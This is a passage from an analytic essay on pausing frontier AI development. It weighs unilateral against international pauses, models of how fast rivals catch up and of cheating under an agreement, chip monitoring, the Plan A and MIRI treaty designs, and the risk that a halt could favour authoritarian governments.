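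Her reply works well against the idea that society would lose interest, but less well against the concern that institutions can outlast the reasons for creating them. The halt on recombinant DNA experiments ended after a year, but the rules for nuclear power have kept construction expensive for decades. A delay of decades would still not be permanent, though it would matter a great deal to people who consider only the interests of those now alive. At the current death rate, about 620 million people die in ten years, so on that view a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by up to 7.6 percentage points to break even.

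The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who declares it. Bostrom thinks a pause by one leading company is the least likely to last too long, because it ends when a competitor catches up. Irving proposes a company pause that ends if others do not join. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no competitor would be outside it.

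## What is left of the gain if rivals keep going or an agreement breaks down?

Companies in several countries develop AI at once, and a pause slows only those that take part and those that copy them. The calculations so far mostly leave this out and treat AI development as a single path that somebody can stop.

| Who pauses | Who slows down | Who keeps going | Time until a rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
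| One company | That company, and rivals that copy it | All other companies | Its lead over the next company |
| The United States | American companies, and Chinese ones that copy them | China's own research | Six months to a year |
| The United States and China | Companies in both countries | Other countries and hidden projects | A couple of years, or longer if other countries join |

### One company

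A company that pauses alone delays the frontier only if it is ahead, and only until the next company catches up. Its pause can still remove some risk. Suppose three companies each cause a third of the cumulative hazard in the 75 percent scenario, and one stops until the others have finished. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.924, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 60 percent.

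That is a favorable case because it assumes the other two companies don't speed up, which they might well do if the paused company's customers and researchers moved to them. The company most willing to stop is also likely to be the most careful of the three, so its share of the hazard may be less than a third.

### One country

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but it expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American models, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies pause, Chinese companies have less to distill, copy or steal.

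In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect an American pause to gain only about six months. They work at MIRI, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. They want a worldwide halt and think a pause by one country is no substitute for it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows what separates the two estimates. He adds a second country, six months behind, to his 18-month scenario. In the simplest version of his model, the follower's monthly progress is

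a + δ(F − F_B),

where a is its own research, F is the leader's capability, F_B is its own capability, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. It catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where u is its progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If it was keeping pace until then, this is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times its original lag. With u = 3.9, the six months become 12. A follower that copies nothing needs only the original six.

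Gan chose the amount of copying to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the 12 months are not independent support for it. He shows that the estimate implies about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, a share nobody has measured. Six months would be the better estimate if Chinese companies could do without American methods.

### How much risk remains

In Gan's main version, the leader can pause for 12.0 months before the follower overtakes it. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country, assuming the freed compute goes to safety research. The middle column assumes the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. In the last column, the follower still has to get through its own.

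| Path | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | – |

A joint pause of 12 months is hardly safer than a pause by the leader alone. An agreement helps mainly because the pause can last longer and the leader keeps its lead.

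The gain depends heavily on whether the leader's success protects everyone else. If it doesn't, a pause by the leader alone lowers the risk by only five percentage points. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the follower learned at the leader's full-speed rate, the risk remaining after the leader's pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent, so a country that pauses alone has good reason to share its safety research freely.

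The very low figures for long joint pauses also depend on safety research staying as productive in the third year as in the first. If the takeoff period would last 36 months at full speed, a three-year joint pause leaves a 10 percent risk.

In this model, two of the domestic rules from the previous section increase the risk if the follower races. A monthly risk ceiling raises it from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule that allows only older models to do AI research raises it to 87 percent. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff period, which lets the follower catch up when models are most dangerous. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly and lower the risk to 41 percent.

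Better security would make a pause by one country more useful. Gan finds that if the follower could copy only half as fast, the leader could pause for 15 months, and the risk would fall to 18 percent. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet keep out hackers working for a government, so a faster race might give China better models to steal. Pausing while those companies improve their security could leave the United States further ahead.

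### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

During a joint pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same while both keep adding chips, so the later a country starts to cheat, the more compute it has. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would therefore find it before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

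Gan works out when this would end a voluntary agreement. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Compared with racing, a country gains 2.2 if it cheats successfully, nothing if the other side catches it and restarts, and 1.5 for certain if it complies. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if its chance of success is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent.

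Suppose inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperating raises that payoff by only 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 0.056. That is enough monitoring to sustain the agreement only if the time available, w, is at least 6.9 months. w falls below that in month 18.9, and from then on the necessary monitoring lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

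| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |

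Gan made up the payoffs behind these dates for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. When he replaces the risks in the game with those of his own scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

The game also assumes that passing the leader's frozen models is a decisive victory. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause passes them, but the leader still completes the takeoff period first. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary advantage, for example in a war.

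Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Monitoring would have to be six times as intense to cut that rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause, and it would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

As long as chips accumulate and a secret project can use them, each side has less and less time to respond, though the dates are less certain than this trend. For an agreement to last, monitoring must improve every year or usable compute must stop growing.

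### What happens when an agreement collapses

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while compute keeps growing. Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, the countries might race with 10 or even 100 times the compute they would otherwise have had.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how fast an intelligence explosion could be under Plan A, in which the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Under either estimate,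 a government would have very little time to notice a problem and correct it.

Methods that accumulate unused during a pause make a breakdown more dangerous. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could apply all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to use them. Each might start out of fear that another was about to, even if none of them wanted a race.

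How much this matters depends on the risk without an agreement. Davidson notes that someone who already expects a 99 percent chance of extinction loses little if the race becomes a hundred times faster. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, because they expect a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, loses much more, since the agreement removes that shortage.

If an agreement collapses with probability q, the overall risk is

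(1 − q) × risk if it holds + q × risk if it collapses.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's own estimate is a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent without the plan and 15 percent if it holds, the plan is worth trying even if every collapse ends in catastrophe, because the overall risk is still only about 56 percent. Someone who starts at 25 percent and expects 5 percent if the plan holds should be more careful, because the whole gain disappears if a collapse carries a risk of more than about 47 percent. Both calculations slightly understate the case for the plan, because they count every damaged agreement as a complete collapse.

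Past agreements give little guidance about q. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that two successive treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until the second expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

### Hidden projects

An agreement can also fail because a country secretly breaks it. The plan estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centers use. It calculates that a country using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

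That estimate depends on how fast methods improve, since better methods let the same hidden chips do more. If efficiency tripled every year, as it roughly does now, a hidden 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips could after just under four years do as much as all of them could at the start. If efficiency tripled every two years instead, this would take less than eight years. For it to take more than ten years, efficiency could grow by no more than about 1.5 times a year.

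These figures assume that the project learns of every new method, that the methods work on small clusters, and that its chips last. Many of the largest past gains appeared only at large scale, and one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A says that AI chips mostly fail after about five years. But under Plan A's publication rule, a hidden project would get the methods without having to develop them.

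The plan predicts that its publication rule would slow research, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can read about. One commenter says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another doubts that regulators could slow progress on methods more than twofold. In that commenter's example, an Indian company publishes too little about a new dataset, rivals copy what they can, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a model that seems only slightly smarter.

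### Two designs for a long halt

Plan A and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose both begin with the United States and China and rely on inspectors who track chips, but they treat the buildup of chips and methods very differently.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Until about 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe, possibly decades |
| New models | Improve under a shared ceiling, then pause at top human level in the mid-2030s | None trained with more than 10²⁴ operations |
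| Chips | Grow about 10,000-fold by 2040, at sites a rival can destroy | Stay in monitored facilities |
| Methods | Companies publish them, and regulators decide which to allow | The agreement bans research that leads toward superintelligence |
| Response to cheating | Each side destroys the other's new compute | Sanctions, and disruption of the project if necessary |

The second design starts from a much lower level of capability. It would cap training below the amount of computation used for some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations), though people could keep using existing models. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

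Those limits are fairly consistent with each other. If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the banned level. Better methods would weaken the limits over time, so the agreement also restricts research. If the agreement collapsed, companies would have fewer new methods to use than if Plan A collapsed, but they could still switch the chips at monitored sites back to training.

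Plan A is designed so that if either the United States or China cheated and the deal collapsed, both would lose the compute they had built since it began. Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and they would need regular coded messages from China to keep running. China's data centers would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States.

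Davidson doubts that the threat of a strike on a cheater's data centers would enforce an agreement. If inspectors took several days to detect cheating, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The other side would also have to strike before the cheater could copy its models elsewhere, and it might hold back for fear of retaliation. That fear is what makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would protect the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centers only by losing its own, along with the factories and robots its economy had come to depend on. The strike would also leave China with about a tenth of America's compute, compared with about half before.

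He leans toward the opposite design, which would stop chip production and let methods improve slowly. If the pause collapsed, less would be ready for use. Governments could also add chips later if they changed their minds, but destroying chips already in use would be very hard. One drawback is that methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Another is that a large model with reasoning people can read is probably safer than a small, efficient one without it.

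A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, so that a new race could start only after 10 to 20 years of rebuilding. The group replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous, because nobody else would have much compute to oppose it with.

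Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who prefers a full shutdown because he expects that people working on alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway. But Soares thinks that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut development down.

### Would a halt help authoritarian governments?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, because powerful AI could let authoritarian governments repress people on a new scale and change the balance of power between countries. Plan A would give up much of that lead, since China would nearly catch up in compute and could read every American method. Davidson thinks that if the deal then broke down, China might well win the race that followed, and a single dictator could end up ruling the world. He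 still judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

Supporters of an agreement reply that a race concentrates power too. Kokotajlo points out to Rodriguez and Cox that a president could use superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, to become a dictator at home. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would have AI of similar strength, and the public could see what values each company had trained into its models. Plan A addresses the worry about a single winner better than the worry about repression, because a government could use even expert-level AI to watch its own citizens.

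Enforcement might also require intrusive surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they believe the present course opens more. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that inspectors need to watch only specialized chips. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret.

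That reply is strong today but weakens as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, the share would fall to about 1 percent in two years and 0.1 percent in four. Astral Codex Ten concedes elsewhere that once university equipment is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could hide it, and that preventing this entirely might take measures that look authoritarian. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two.

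It is also unclear who would decide what the agreement allows. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how the two countries could see and destroy each other's compute, but barely explains how they would settle disputes. They would have to agree when to raise the shared ceiling and which methods to forbid, and a country that kept losing those arguments would have more reason to leave.
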